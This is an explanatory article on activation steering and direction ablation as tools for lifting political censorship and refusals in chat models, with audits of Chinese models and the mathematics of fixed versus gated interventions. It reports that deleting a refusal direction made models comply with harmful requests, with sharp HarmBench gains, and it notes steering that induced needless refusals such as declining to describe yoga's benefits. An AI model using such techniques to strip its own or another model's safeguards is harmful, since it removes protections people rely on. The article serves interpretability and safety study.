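# Why steering vectors can fail on political censorship and other entangled behaviours in chat models

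## How steering vectors work, and why censored chat models are used to test them

A steering vector is a list of numbers that an experimenter adds to a language model's internal state while the model generates text, to change what it writes. The model's weights do not change, and the experimenter uses the same vector for every prompt. Since 2023 researchers have used steering vectors to shift the sentiment and topic of text, make chat models more or less sycophantic, and switch refusals on and off.

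Political censorship looks like a harder case. Chat models from Chinese developers often refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, or answer them falsely, yet the same models sometimes answer the same questions correctly. The question is whether adding one vector can make a model state a fact that it knows but that its developer has trained it not to state. Here, "knows" means only that some other method, which gives the model no information about the topic, can get it to state the fact.

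### The residual stream

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It starts by looking up a vector for each token of the prompt. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the passage of the token at position i through one layer, leaving out details such as normalisation, as

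x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Researchers call this running total the residual stream; the usual reference is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021). Several censorship experiments use Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in which the vector has 4,096 entries. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

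Every later layer takes its input from the same sum, so a vector that an experimenter adds halfway through the network affects those layers as an earlier layer's output would. The effect on the model's output is hard to predict because many nonlinear steps come in between, so multiplying the added vector by the final matrix is not enough to show which words it will make more likely.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then train the base model on dialogues and on judgements of which replies are better. The result is a chat model, which follows instructions but declines some of them. A chat model receives each request inside a template of marker tokens. Researchers often take measurements at the markers that follow the request, because by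 then the model has processed the whole request but has not begun its reply.

Much of the political censorship probably comes from this second round of training. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that censored Qwen3 models stated more true facts when they continued a plain document without the chat template. However, the document also ended with a line for an "Unbiased AI" to complete, so removing the template may not explain the whole improvement.

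### The recipe

The standard procedure has five steps.

1. Write two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest and in as little else as possible.
2. Run the model on every prompt and record the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. The last token is the common choice, because attention has by then gathered information from the whole prompt.
3. Average the recorded vectors within each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a mean-difference vector.
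4. Do the same at other layers, and keep the layer whose vector works best on prompts held back for the purpose. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes a sweep over every layer of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, at three sizes.
5. While the model generates, replace the activation h at that layer with h′ = h + αv. The number α is the dose. A negative dose pushes the other way.

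Averaging tends to cancel incidental differences in wording within each set and leaves in v whatever differs systematically between the sets, including differences the experimenter did not intend. For example, a vector built by subtracting the mean activations for questions about a Western massacre from those for questions about Tiananmen will encode information about China as well as censorship.

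Suppose the residual stream had two entries instead of thousands. Two prompts that the model refuses give the activations (4, 3) and (6, 5), with average (5, 4). Two prompts that it answers give (1, 1) and (3, −1), with average (2, 0). Then v = (5, 4) − (2, 0) = (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Now suppose a new prompt has h = (2, 1), near the answered ones. Adding v with a dose of 1 moves it to (5, 5), close to the refused average, and if the later layers treat that region as usual, the model refuses. A dose of −1 moves a refused prompt from (5, 5) to (2, 1). A dose of 3 moves the new prompt from (2, 1) to (11, 13), far from any activation the model produced without steering, which is one way to picture why large doses spoil the text.

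Steering is easy to confuse with two other methods, ablation and adapters. Adding a steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount in the same direction. Ablation removes a direction by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along v, so the size of the change depends on the prompt, but the change is always along the same line. An adapter is a small trained module that computes a correction from the activation, h′ = h + A(h), so both the size and the direction of the change can vary between prompts.

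In the toy example, removal starts by scaling v to length 1, which gives v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). The refused prompt at (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along v̂, and subtracting 7v̂ leaves (0.8, −0.6). The answered prompt at (2, 1) has a component of 2, and subtracting 2v̂ also leaves (0.8, −0.6). The two prompts differed only along v, so after removal later layers receive the same input for both. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) also gives removal an adjustable strength, α: h′ = h − α(h·v̂)v̂. At α = 1 the component becomes zero. Above 1 it changes sign, so a strong "removal" pushes the activation in the opposite direction.

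Adding a steering vector does not adjust for how much of the behaviour a prompt already evokes, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists among the method's major limitations.

### From word arithmetic to a refusal direction

The idea behind steering vectors is older than chat models. In the word vectors of the early 2010s, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave a vector close to the one for "queen". By 2016, researchers could add a smile to a face by moving along one direction in an image generator's latent space. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues found vectors that made a frozen language model produce chosen sentences, but each vector required a separate optimisation run.

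In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) dropped the optimisation. Their method, activation addition, runs the model on a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the scaled difference to the model's activations as it processes another prompt. Given "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love. In GPT-2-XL, an older and fairly small model, adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2 per cent to more than 90 per cent. A topic is an easy target because a completion counts as a success if it contains related words, whether or not it is true.

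A few months later, still in the method's first year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) placed such methods in a wider programme in *Representation Engineering*. They separated reading, which means finding where a model represents a concept such as honesty, from control, which means changing that representation, and warned that a vector that works well for reading may work poorly for control. They also pointed out that a fixed vector pushes the model the same way whatever the input. To address this, they proposed computing a new vector for each input, by running the input under two opposed prompts, or training small adapters to reproduce the resulting shift.

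In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023, often cited under the name Rimsky) used a data set of prompt pairs instead of a single pair. The two prompts in each pair were the same multiple-choice question with different answer letters at the end, and averaging over many pairs made the vector less noisy. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor. The team tested seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat, and the vectors worked best at around layer 13. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the average probability of the answer showing corrigibility (willingness to let developers change the system) was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at a dose of 1 and 0.45 at a dose of −1. Adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Larger doses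 degraded open-ended text, so the team kept to a narrow range.

Arditi and colleagues made steering look like a plausible way to remove censorship. For each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, they computed the mean-difference vector between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at each marker token after the instruction. They then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the vector that best removed refusals when deleted, best caused refusals when added, and otherwise disturbed the model least. Deleting the vector's direction at every layer and token made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding the vector at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Google's Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

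The team also built the deletion permanently into the weights, which has the same effect. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share that succeeded against Qwen 7B rose from 7 per cent to 79 per cent. For Llama 2 7B, it rose from zero to 23 per cent with the default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and to 80 per cent without it. Most important for the question of suppressed facts, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and arithmetic stayed within the margin of error for nearly all the models. Only scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell consistently, by between 1 and 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. The refusal direction therefore carried little of these models' general knowledge.

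Arditi and colleagues offered their direction as an existence proof and said they did not know what it meant. They found it by contrasting harmful and harmless requests, so it could represent "danger" as well as "refuse". Later work has found that one direction can be enough to change refusal without accounting for all of it. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction, found at the instruction, from a refusal direction, found at the tokens after it, and that Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, from safety refusals to admissions that a task is beyond the model, and finds a distinct direction for each. Adding any of these directions produces much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and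 refusing too much, but deleting one leaves other components of refusal in place.

### The hypothesis underneath

All of these methods rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) stated it in the form most later papers use. The hypothesis has a weak version, that some of the features a network uses are directions, and a strong version, that all of them are. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) disputes the strong version. The circular arrangement it reports for the days of the week and the months of the year is now the standard counterexample.

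For steering to work, a particular behaviour only has to respond to movement along a line at a particular layer of a particular model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about linearity is properly testable only if it names the model, the location, the feature and the data. Many of the papers it surveys assume linearity to justify their tools without testing it in their own setting. One of its examples shows why the choice of feature matters. Nanda and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that try to read a concept from activations, on a small model of the board game Othello. Probes for black and white pieces were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code, but probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99 per cent. A vector that fails to undo censorship might likewise fail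 because the experimenter chose the wrong contrast.

Lee and colleagues also stress that a probe can read a concept that the model's later computation does not use. Only an intervention can establish that the model uses it. Similarly, finding a curved representation does not rule out that the model computes with a linear one. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) shows that number representations in a Qwen model have curved structure, but that linear ones play a causal part when the model compares two numbers.

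Even a perfectly linear feature can be hard to steer if it is entangled with another, which is a separate problem from nonlinearity. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls two feature directions entangled when they are not at right angles, so that moving along one also moves the other. In the toy example, if the first entry had stored something the model needs to recall about an event, adding (3, 4) would have shifted that by 3 along with the tendency to refuse. Some overlap is unavoidable, because networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions, and a space has room for only as many perpendicular directions as dimensions. The practical question is how much a feature's direction overlaps with others, and with which ones.

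### Why censorship is a useful test

To study hidden knowledge, researchers have usually had to train a model to keep a secret or pursue a concealed goal, then test their methods on it. Casademunt and colleagues object that behaviour trained in this way may be unusually narrow and easy to find, or unlike what goes wrong in real products. Chinese chat models, by contrast, are in public use, and their censorship was not created for an experiment.

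The topics are also known in advance and the facts are on record. Frank calls the situation an "unusually clean natural experiment" for these reasons and because models respond so differently to identical prompts: some produce propaganda, some give the facts and some evade. He also paired each sensitive question with a similar one, matching Tiananmen with the 1970 Kent State shootings, and the camps in Xinjiang with the American internment of Japanese Americans. If a model answers one and dodges the other, a general tendency to avoid state violence can't alone explain the difference. Frank separates detection, in which the model internally registers that a topic is sensitive, from routing, the learned step that turns a detected topic into a policy such as refusing, evading or answering. He infers routing from what happens when he intervenes, and does not claim to have found a module that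 performs it.

There is good evidence that censored models contain facts they leave out of their answers. Casademunt and colleagues wrote 90 questions on 12 censored topics and listed more than 1,500 true facts that the answers could include. Across ten attempts at each question, the smaller of their two Qwen3 models gave 26 per cent of the facts. That rose to 73 per cent after they fine-tuned it on examples of honesty unrelated to China, which could not have taught it about events such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. The figures depend on the choice of questions, which the team took from the worst-answered of 960, and on the answer key, which came from an uncensored American model and was checked by a second model.

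Censorship is also a harder test of a steering vector than refusal. Any intervention that stops a refusal counts as a success, but when a model answers fluently and falsely, the intervention has to replace the false claims with a particular set of facts. Casademunt and colleagues chose questions that tend to draw falsehoods for roughly this reason. They expected that removing the refusal direction would largely lift the censorship on questions the model always refuses.

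Sanchez (2026) reports in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* that steering vectors failed where small adapters succeeded, and suggests that the routing of censored topics is "too entangled for linear direction addition to separate" and that an adapter's nonlinear capacity may be necessary. These three claims need different evidence. Testing whether fixed vectors fail on censorship requires trying enough of them, on enough models, at sensible strengths. A failed vector alone cannot show that entanglement or nonlinearity is the cause, because a badly chosen contrast or layer would also make it fail, so identifying the cause requires evidence about what the network computes. Only a comparison between linear and nonlinear adapters can show whether the remedy has to be nonlinear.

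## What censored models say: audits of refusals, evasions and state-aligned answers

To judge whether an intervention has lifted censorship, we need to know how the model behaved beforehand. Audits of released models measure how often they refuse, change the subject, give the government's account or get the facts wrong.

### Refusals and inaccurate answers

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Four models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025), and the other five were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT. Every question asked the model to introduce a person, event, organisation, law or similar subject. The subjects came from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese-language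 Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked nearly all the models each question in 100 separate conversations.

They counted a short reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot", and an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key parts of the correct one. For instance, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her.

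Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of the time, DeepSeek 36 per cent, Ernie Bot 32 per cent and ChatGLM 10 per cent. No American model refused more than 3 per cent of the time. DeepSeek had the highest rate of complete inaccuracy, about 22 per cent, followed by Ernie Bot at about 18 per cent. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at 8 to 9 per cent, were not statistically distinguishable from GPT-3.5 at 6 per cent.

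BaiChuan's inaccuracy rate is low partly because it seldom answered. The regression in Pan and Xu's supporting information covers all 145 questions for every model it includes, which suggests that refusals count as "not inaccurate". If so, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan did give and about a third of DeepSeek's were completely inaccurate. An intervention that made BaiChuan answer every question could increase the number of false answers it gives.

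Pan and Xu sort the inaccurate answers into refutation, avoidance and fabrication. In a refutation, the model disputes the question. One replied that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. In an avoidance, the model leaves out the main point, as when one described Chinese internet policy without mentioning the Great Firewall. In a fabrication, it invents an answer. One model introduced Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. Fabrications are hard to interpret because, as Pan and Xu acknowledge, a model may also invent an answer when its training data contained little about the subject, and a steering vector cannot bring out a fact that the model never learned.

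Pan and Xu think China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require companies to restrict political content, are probably an important cause of the gap between Chinese and American models. The gap was much smaller on the 30 least sensitive questions, which makes a general difference in quality or culture a less likely explanation. However, the study is observational, and they do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the gap.

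The audits also accessed models through the companies' online interfaces, where a separate filter that steering cannot affect may block a question or an answer. The experiments in later sections therefore use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the company's servers.

### State-aligned answers and deflections

Frank tested open-weight models with 16 accusatory or provocative questions in Chinese on eight sensitive topics. Two human raters coded 128 answers, 32 from each of four models. Half came from unmodified models and half from models in which he had removed an unrelated direction as a control. Removing it did not change the amount of propaganda. The "State-aligned" row below covers what Frank calls propaganda. An answer can fall into more than one category.

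| Answers that were | Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | DeepSeek-R1-7B (DeepSeek) | GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| State-aligned | 94% | 78% | 0% | 9% |
| Evasive | 12% | 41% | 3% | 59% |
| Wrong on facts | 22% | 34% | 0% | 19% |
| Accurate | 3% | 0% | 88% | 34% |

Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B never refused, but hardly any of their answers were accurate. The raters found wrong facts in only 22 per cent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, so most of its state-aligned answers must have relied on selection and emphasis. GLM-4-9B, also Chinese, either answered accurately or refused. Phi-4-mini, the Western comparison, mostly evaded. The wording of the questions may explain some of that, because Frank found that Microsoft's model balked only at provocative phrasings, whereas Chinese models refused even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen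 Square. The raters also agreed least on evasion. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect), was 0.40 for evasion, 0.79 for propaganda and 1.0 for refusal.

Audits from the second half of 2026 find the same variety in newer models. The German company Aleph Alpha tested models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI on 967 sensitive topics. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), the models gave balanced answers in only 17 to 41 per cent of cases, and otherwise repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused. But *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) quotes GLM-5.3 Flash answering "Yes" when asked whether China violates human rights, and calling the violations extensively documented.

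Deflections, such as advice to use official channels, are easy to miss. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, for help with lawful political activity such as a petition. Versions of each request differed only in the place names and the word for the government. In English, the models refused 86 per cent of requests set in China and 24 per cent of the same requests set in a foreign democracy. In Chinese, the gap in outright refusals was 42 percentage points smaller, but 23 per cent of the answers to political requests were deflections, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting deflections as failures to help widened the gap in Chinese, but it remained smaller than in English.

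### Fewer refusals in newer Qwen models

Newer models in Alibaba's Qwen family give more state-aligned answers, and the latest ones refuse less often. Frank had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the answers to his 16 Chinese questions from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (pure propaganda), leaving out refusals. Qwen2.5-7B, from 2024, refused 6 per cent of the questions and averaged 4.33 on the rest. Qwen3-8B, from 2025, refused 25 per cent and averaged 4.83. The 2026 models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, refused none and averaged 5.00, although two of the larger model's answers were short scripted replies that Gemini also marked as resembling refusals. All these models scored about 1 on matched questions about Western events.

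The fall in refusals from 25 per cent to zero is a change of four answers out of 16, and refusals had risen from one to four in the previous generation. Frank calls the trend suggestive.

A much larger study of models that read images as well as text found similar results. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 21,708 trials on nine open-weight models. Most trials asked for a description of a politically sensitive picture, and some named the subject in text alone. Across four Qwen generations, with 2,412 trials each, state-aligned answers rose from 4.8 to 7.2, 21.4 and then 33.0 per cent. Refusals fell from 9.0 to 5.4 and then 2.0 per cent, before rising to 4.6 per cent. The four models differ in size, and the last also has a new architecture, so the figures do not establish that Alibaba changed its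 policy.

In three-quarters of the state-aligned answers, the model replaced the sensitive subject with a harmless one. One answer described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade, and another called a detention facility a vocational training centre. Yang and colleagues ran a keyword detector over the answers, and it caught 73 per cent of refusals but under 5 per cent of state-aligned answers.

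### How far to trust the counts

Frank's largest survey covered 46 models, of which 38 gave usable data. For each, he measured how much more often it censored questions about China than matched questions about other countries. He started with eight questions of each kind, so one changed answer moved the result by 12.5 percentage points. When he repeated the survey with 32, most of the large effects disappeared. The gap for Moonshot's Kimi-K2 fell from 88 points to 9, and the gap for one version of DeepSeek V3 fell from 75 to −3. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE rose from −50 to 74. Only four models had gaps above 20 points in the repeat survey: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38 and a model from Meituan at 21. Many steering experiments also use a few dozen prompts or fewer, and a vector's apparent success or failure on eight questions is weak evidence of whether it works.

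The questions in this survey were in English, so a model with a small gap may still be censored. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) that this later Kimi model's answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English.

Most audits use another language model to grade the answers. Frank tested this method by comparing three AI judges with a human rater on 96 answers from his experiments on removing directions. The human classed 16 per cent as evasive, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 32 per cent and Gemini 45 per cent. The human agreed on 14 of the 43 answers that Gemini classed as evasive, and rated most of the others partly factual, generic or accurate. The same Gemini model produced the propaganda scores for the Qwen family, so those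 may be too high. Still, it gave GLM-4-9B an average of 1.08 on the same Chinese questions, which fits the human raters' finding of no propaganda in that model's answers. The ranking therefore looks sound, though the exact scores may not be.

Yang and colleagues found the opposite error. Their two AI judges missed more than half of the answers that a majority of three human experts called state-aligned. The two studies gave their judges different tasks. Frank's judges chose among eight labels for answers that an intervention had altered, some of them incoherent, while Yang and colleagues asked theirs a yes-or-no question about ordinary answers. These results don't provide a standard correction for AI judges, so each steering experiment needs its own check against human raters.

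### Whether the models know the facts

A censored answer can be misleading about what a model has learned. Zhipu's GLM-Z1 gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, Hong Kong and censorship, and the answers it did give averaged 3.75 on the propaganda scale. The same caution applies to a CBS News report, *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI* (2026), which described Qwen as having "no memory of Tiananmen Square". If that were literally true, steering would have nothing to recover.

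GLM-Z1's English answers show that it has the facts, but not why its Chinese answers differ. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in AI training data. In the trials by Yang and colleagues, a Chinese prompt raised the odds of a state-aligned answer by a factor of about 3.7, with no clear difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models. Some of the difference between languages may therefore come from Chinese text in the pretraining data rather than from later training to censor.

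Contradictory answers to the same question in the same language are better evidence of suppression. Casademunt and colleagues repeatedly asked Qwen3 one question about Uyghurs. Its answers were usually false, but occasionally one was truthful and included specific facts from the researchers' answer key. A model that had not learned these facts would be unlikely to produce them by chance.

Ending refusals would not be enough to bring out such facts. Qwen3.5-4B refused none of Frank's Chinese questions, so an intervention that acted only on refusal would leave its state-aligned answers unchanged. Experiments therefore have to score refusal and factual accuracy separately. In Casademunt and colleagues' honesty test, an AI grader first marks refusals, then rates each remaining answer for honesty and records whether it mentions, omits or contradicts each known fact.

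Audits of omissions need uncensored models for comparison, because those models also leave out a great deal. In the Chinese-language trials by Yang and colleagues, 92 per cent of answers from the non-Chinese models lacked an expected fact or contained an error, compared with 84 per cent from the Chinese ones. State-aligned answers differed in the kind of failure. Among answers with missing or wrong facts, 57 per cent of the state-aligned ones invented or relabelled something, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

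## When adding a fixed vector can work and when it cannot: the mathematics

A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount, but the effect of that shift on later layers can differ from prompt to prompt. Whether one vector can bring out many different facts depends on how much this effect varies.

### Slope and curvature

Let f(h) be a score that rises as the model gets closer to the wanted behaviour. For a suppressed fact, a natural choice is the log-probability margin that Sanchez uses, which is the log-probability of a true completion minus that of the likeliest false one. A positive margin means that the model prefers the truth. If f is smooth, adding a dose α of the vector v gives

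f(h + αv) = f(h) + α ∇f(h)·v + ½α² vᵀH(h)v + higher-order terms

Here the gradient, ∇f(h), lists how fast the score changes with each entry of the activation. Its dot product with v is the slope of the score along the vector. The Hessian, H(h), is the matrix of second derivatives, and vᵀH(h)v is the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes as the dose grows.

Suppose three prompts have slopes of 2, 0.5 and −1. A dose of 0.1 changes their scores by about 0.2, 0.05 and −0.1. The average change is positive, so the vector appears to work, but it makes the third answer worse. Reversing the vector improves the third answer and makes the other two worse. A small dose can therefore improve every answer only if all the slopes have the same sign.

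The size of the slope matters as well, because suppressed facts start from very different margins. Sanchez's 31 facts had margins from about +18 to −18 in Qwen3-8B-Base. A dose that raises one fact's margin from −1 to just above zero may leave another's far below zero.

The slope is a reliable guide only for small moves. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) expands the log-odds of a behaviour around a reference activation, such as the midpoint between two class averages. It shows that the error of this straight-line estimate is at most ½L times the squared distance from that point, where L is an upper limit on the curvature. If L is 0.1, the error is at most 0.05 at a distance of 1 and at most 5 at a distance of 10.

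Curvature explains how a small dose can help and a larger one can harm. With a slope of 2 and a curvature of −2, a dose of α changes the score by 2α − α², which is a gain of 1 at a dose of 1, no change at a dose of 2 and a loss of 3 at a dose of 3. Another prompt with the same slope and half the curvature would do best at a dose of 2, where the first prompt has lost its whole gain.

This rise and fall does not show that the model routes censored topics nonlinearly. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) splits the curvature of a steered model's loss into two parts. The first is JᵀSJ, where S describes the curvature of the final softmax and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which the final token scores change with the steered activation. The second comes from the curvature of the later layers. The softmax part would remain even if those layers were linear.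 When a vector pushes some prompts the wrong way, the paper attributes this to differences in J between inputs.

A three-token example isolates the effect of the softmax. Suppose that an evasive token has a score of 2, the correct "1989" has 0 and the loaded "massacre" has −2, and that each unit of dose adds 0, 1 and 2 to these scores, respectively. Without steering, "1989" has a probability of 12 per cent. At a dose of 2, all three tokens tie at 33 per cent. At a dose of 4, "1989" falls back to 12 per cent and "massacre" reaches 87 per cent. Each increase in dose raises the score of "1989", but no dose makes it the single most likely token.

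Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that this hump is the usual pattern in a simplified model whose token scores are a linear function of the activation. As the dose of a mean-difference vector grows, the probability of most tokens rises and then falls, and only the tokens most strongly tied to the target concept keep becoming more likely. The dose at which a token's probability peaks differs between contexts. The proof assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly and that each context contains a single concept, but they found the same hump in real language models.

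They also show that, under the same assumption of perfect training, any steering worsens the model's average predictions on its training data. A perfectly trained model is at its optimum, so the first-order term is zero and, for small doses, the harm grows with the square of the dose. Halving the dose cuts the harm to about a quarter, while the benefit, which is first-order, falls only by half. This is a reason to prefer the smallest dose that works.

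At very large doses, the output of a transformer stops depending on the prompt. Real transformers normalise the activation before the final matrix, so once αv is much larger than everything else, only the direction of v affects the output. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards joy at a dose of 200, tokens such as "happiness" and "laughter" were among the most likely. That might count as success for a general concept like joy, but it can't for suppressed facts, because questions about Tiananmen and Xinjiang would get the same next word.

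### When the mean difference is the right vector

Two theorems justify the standard practice of using the mean difference as the steering vector, under conditions that suppressed facts may not meet. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of activations, h₊ for the wanted behaviour and h₋ for the unwanted one. They prove that the mean difference is the single vector v that minimises the average of ‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖². If every pair differs by the same vector, the mean difference recovers that vector exactly.

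When pairs differ by different vectors, the mean difference is right only on average. If two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the mean is (3, 0), which misses each by 1. If they differ by (3, 0) and (−3, 0), the mean is (0, 0), and adding it changes nothing. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) makes the same point about cancellation and contrasts the mean difference with Fisher's criterion, an older method for finding a direction that separates the class averages while keeping the spread within each class small.

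In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest change to activations of the unwanted class that makes the two class averages equal. They allow any function of the form Wh + b, and the best one again adds the difference of the averages. Once the averages match, no linear classifier can separate the classes better than chance. A nonlinear classifier still might, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear. If the spread of the two classes must match too, adding a fixed vector is not enough, and the activations must also be multiplied by a matrix.

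Both theorems are about distances between activations, not the behaviour score f. The vector that best moves one set of activations onto another may still have little effect on later layers, or the wrong effect. Im and Li's experiments show that the best available vector can still work poorly for some behaviours. On seven behaviours in a Llama chat model, the mean difference beat three other ways of computing a vector every time, but its accuracy on two-option questions ranged from 90 per cent for refusal and corrigibility down to 62 per cent for wealth-seeking.

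### Constant, linear and gated corrections at the last layer

The limits of a fixed vector are easiest to see after the last layer, where Sanchez placed his adapters. If we ignore normalisation, each token's score is w·h, where h is the hidden state and w is the token's row in the final matrix. Adding αv to h changes the score by αw·v, which does not depend on h, so any given token's score shifts by the same amount in every context.

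Consider two questions with one-word answers. The correct answer to "Did troops fire on protesters in Beijing in June 1989?" is "Yes", but the model scores "No" higher. The correct answer to "Did the protests end without bloodshed?" is "No", but the model scores "Yes" higher. Let p be the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No". Suppose p is −1 for the first question and +1 for the second, so both have a margin of −1.

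If a vector adds c to p, the margins become −1 + c and −1 − c. At c = 2, for example, they are +1 and −3. Their sum is always −2, so no vector makes both positive. Restoring normalisation does not help in models that use RMSNorm, the common form. RMSNorm divides the activation by its overall size and multiplies each entry by a fixed number, which can change the size of p but not which answer scores higher.

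The argument is exact only for a choice between single tokens. In whole sentences, the later words of the true and false versions follow different text, so the softmax totals no longer cancel and a constant shift in scores can change the margins by different amounts. Even so, a vector at the last layer gives only coarse control. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained one to improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B at mathematics, and it mainly made replies begin with "To". Appending that word to each prompt gave the unsteered model about three-quarters of the same gain.

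A rank-one linear map can correct the answers to both questions. It has the form A(h) = a(b·h), which scales the vector a by the dot product of b and the activation h. Let h = (x, p), with values (1, −1) for the first question and (−1, 1) for the second. If b = (1, 0) and a = (0, 2), adding A(h) to h adds 2x to p, so p becomes +1 for the first question and −1 for the second. Both answers are now right, with margins of +1.

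Direction removal is also a rank-one linear map, but it can only read and write along the same line. Removing the direction (0, 1) at a dose of 2 reverses p, which happens to correct the answers to both questions but would also reverse a correct answer. If a third question has the activation (1, 1) and the model already prefers the right answer, "Yes", removal takes p to −1, while the map that reads x takes it to 3.

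No linear map can produce certain patterns of answers. Let x₁ be +1 if an event happened and −1 if it is invented. Let x₂ be +1 if the question is direct ("Did it happen?") and −1 if it is reversed ("Is it false that it happened?"). The right answer is "Yes" when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and "No" when they differ. Suppose p = 0 in all four cases, so the model favours neither answer, and the activations differ only in x₁ and x₂.

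A linear map with an added constant shifts p by ax₁ + bx₂ + c. The shifts at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to 2c, and so do the shifts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first sum must be positive and the second negative, so no choice of a, b and c works.

A gated adapter can, because it multiplies one function of the activation by another. Sanchez writes his two adapters as

linear: A(h) = (hW_downᵀ)W_upᵀ

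gated: A(h) = (σ(hW_gᵀ) ⊙ (hW_uᵀ))W_dᵀ

where ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. In the usual SwiGLU form, the gate is s(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so s(1) is 0.73 and s(−1) is −0.27. Two gated units, one of them subtracted from the other, give the required signs.

| x₁, x₂ | Sign needed | Linear map with constant, x₁ + x₂ − 1 | s(x₁)x₂ | s(−x₁)x₂ | Gated shift (difference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | + | 1 | 0.73 | −0.27 | 1 |
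| 1, −1 | − | −1 | −0.73 | 0.27 | −1 |
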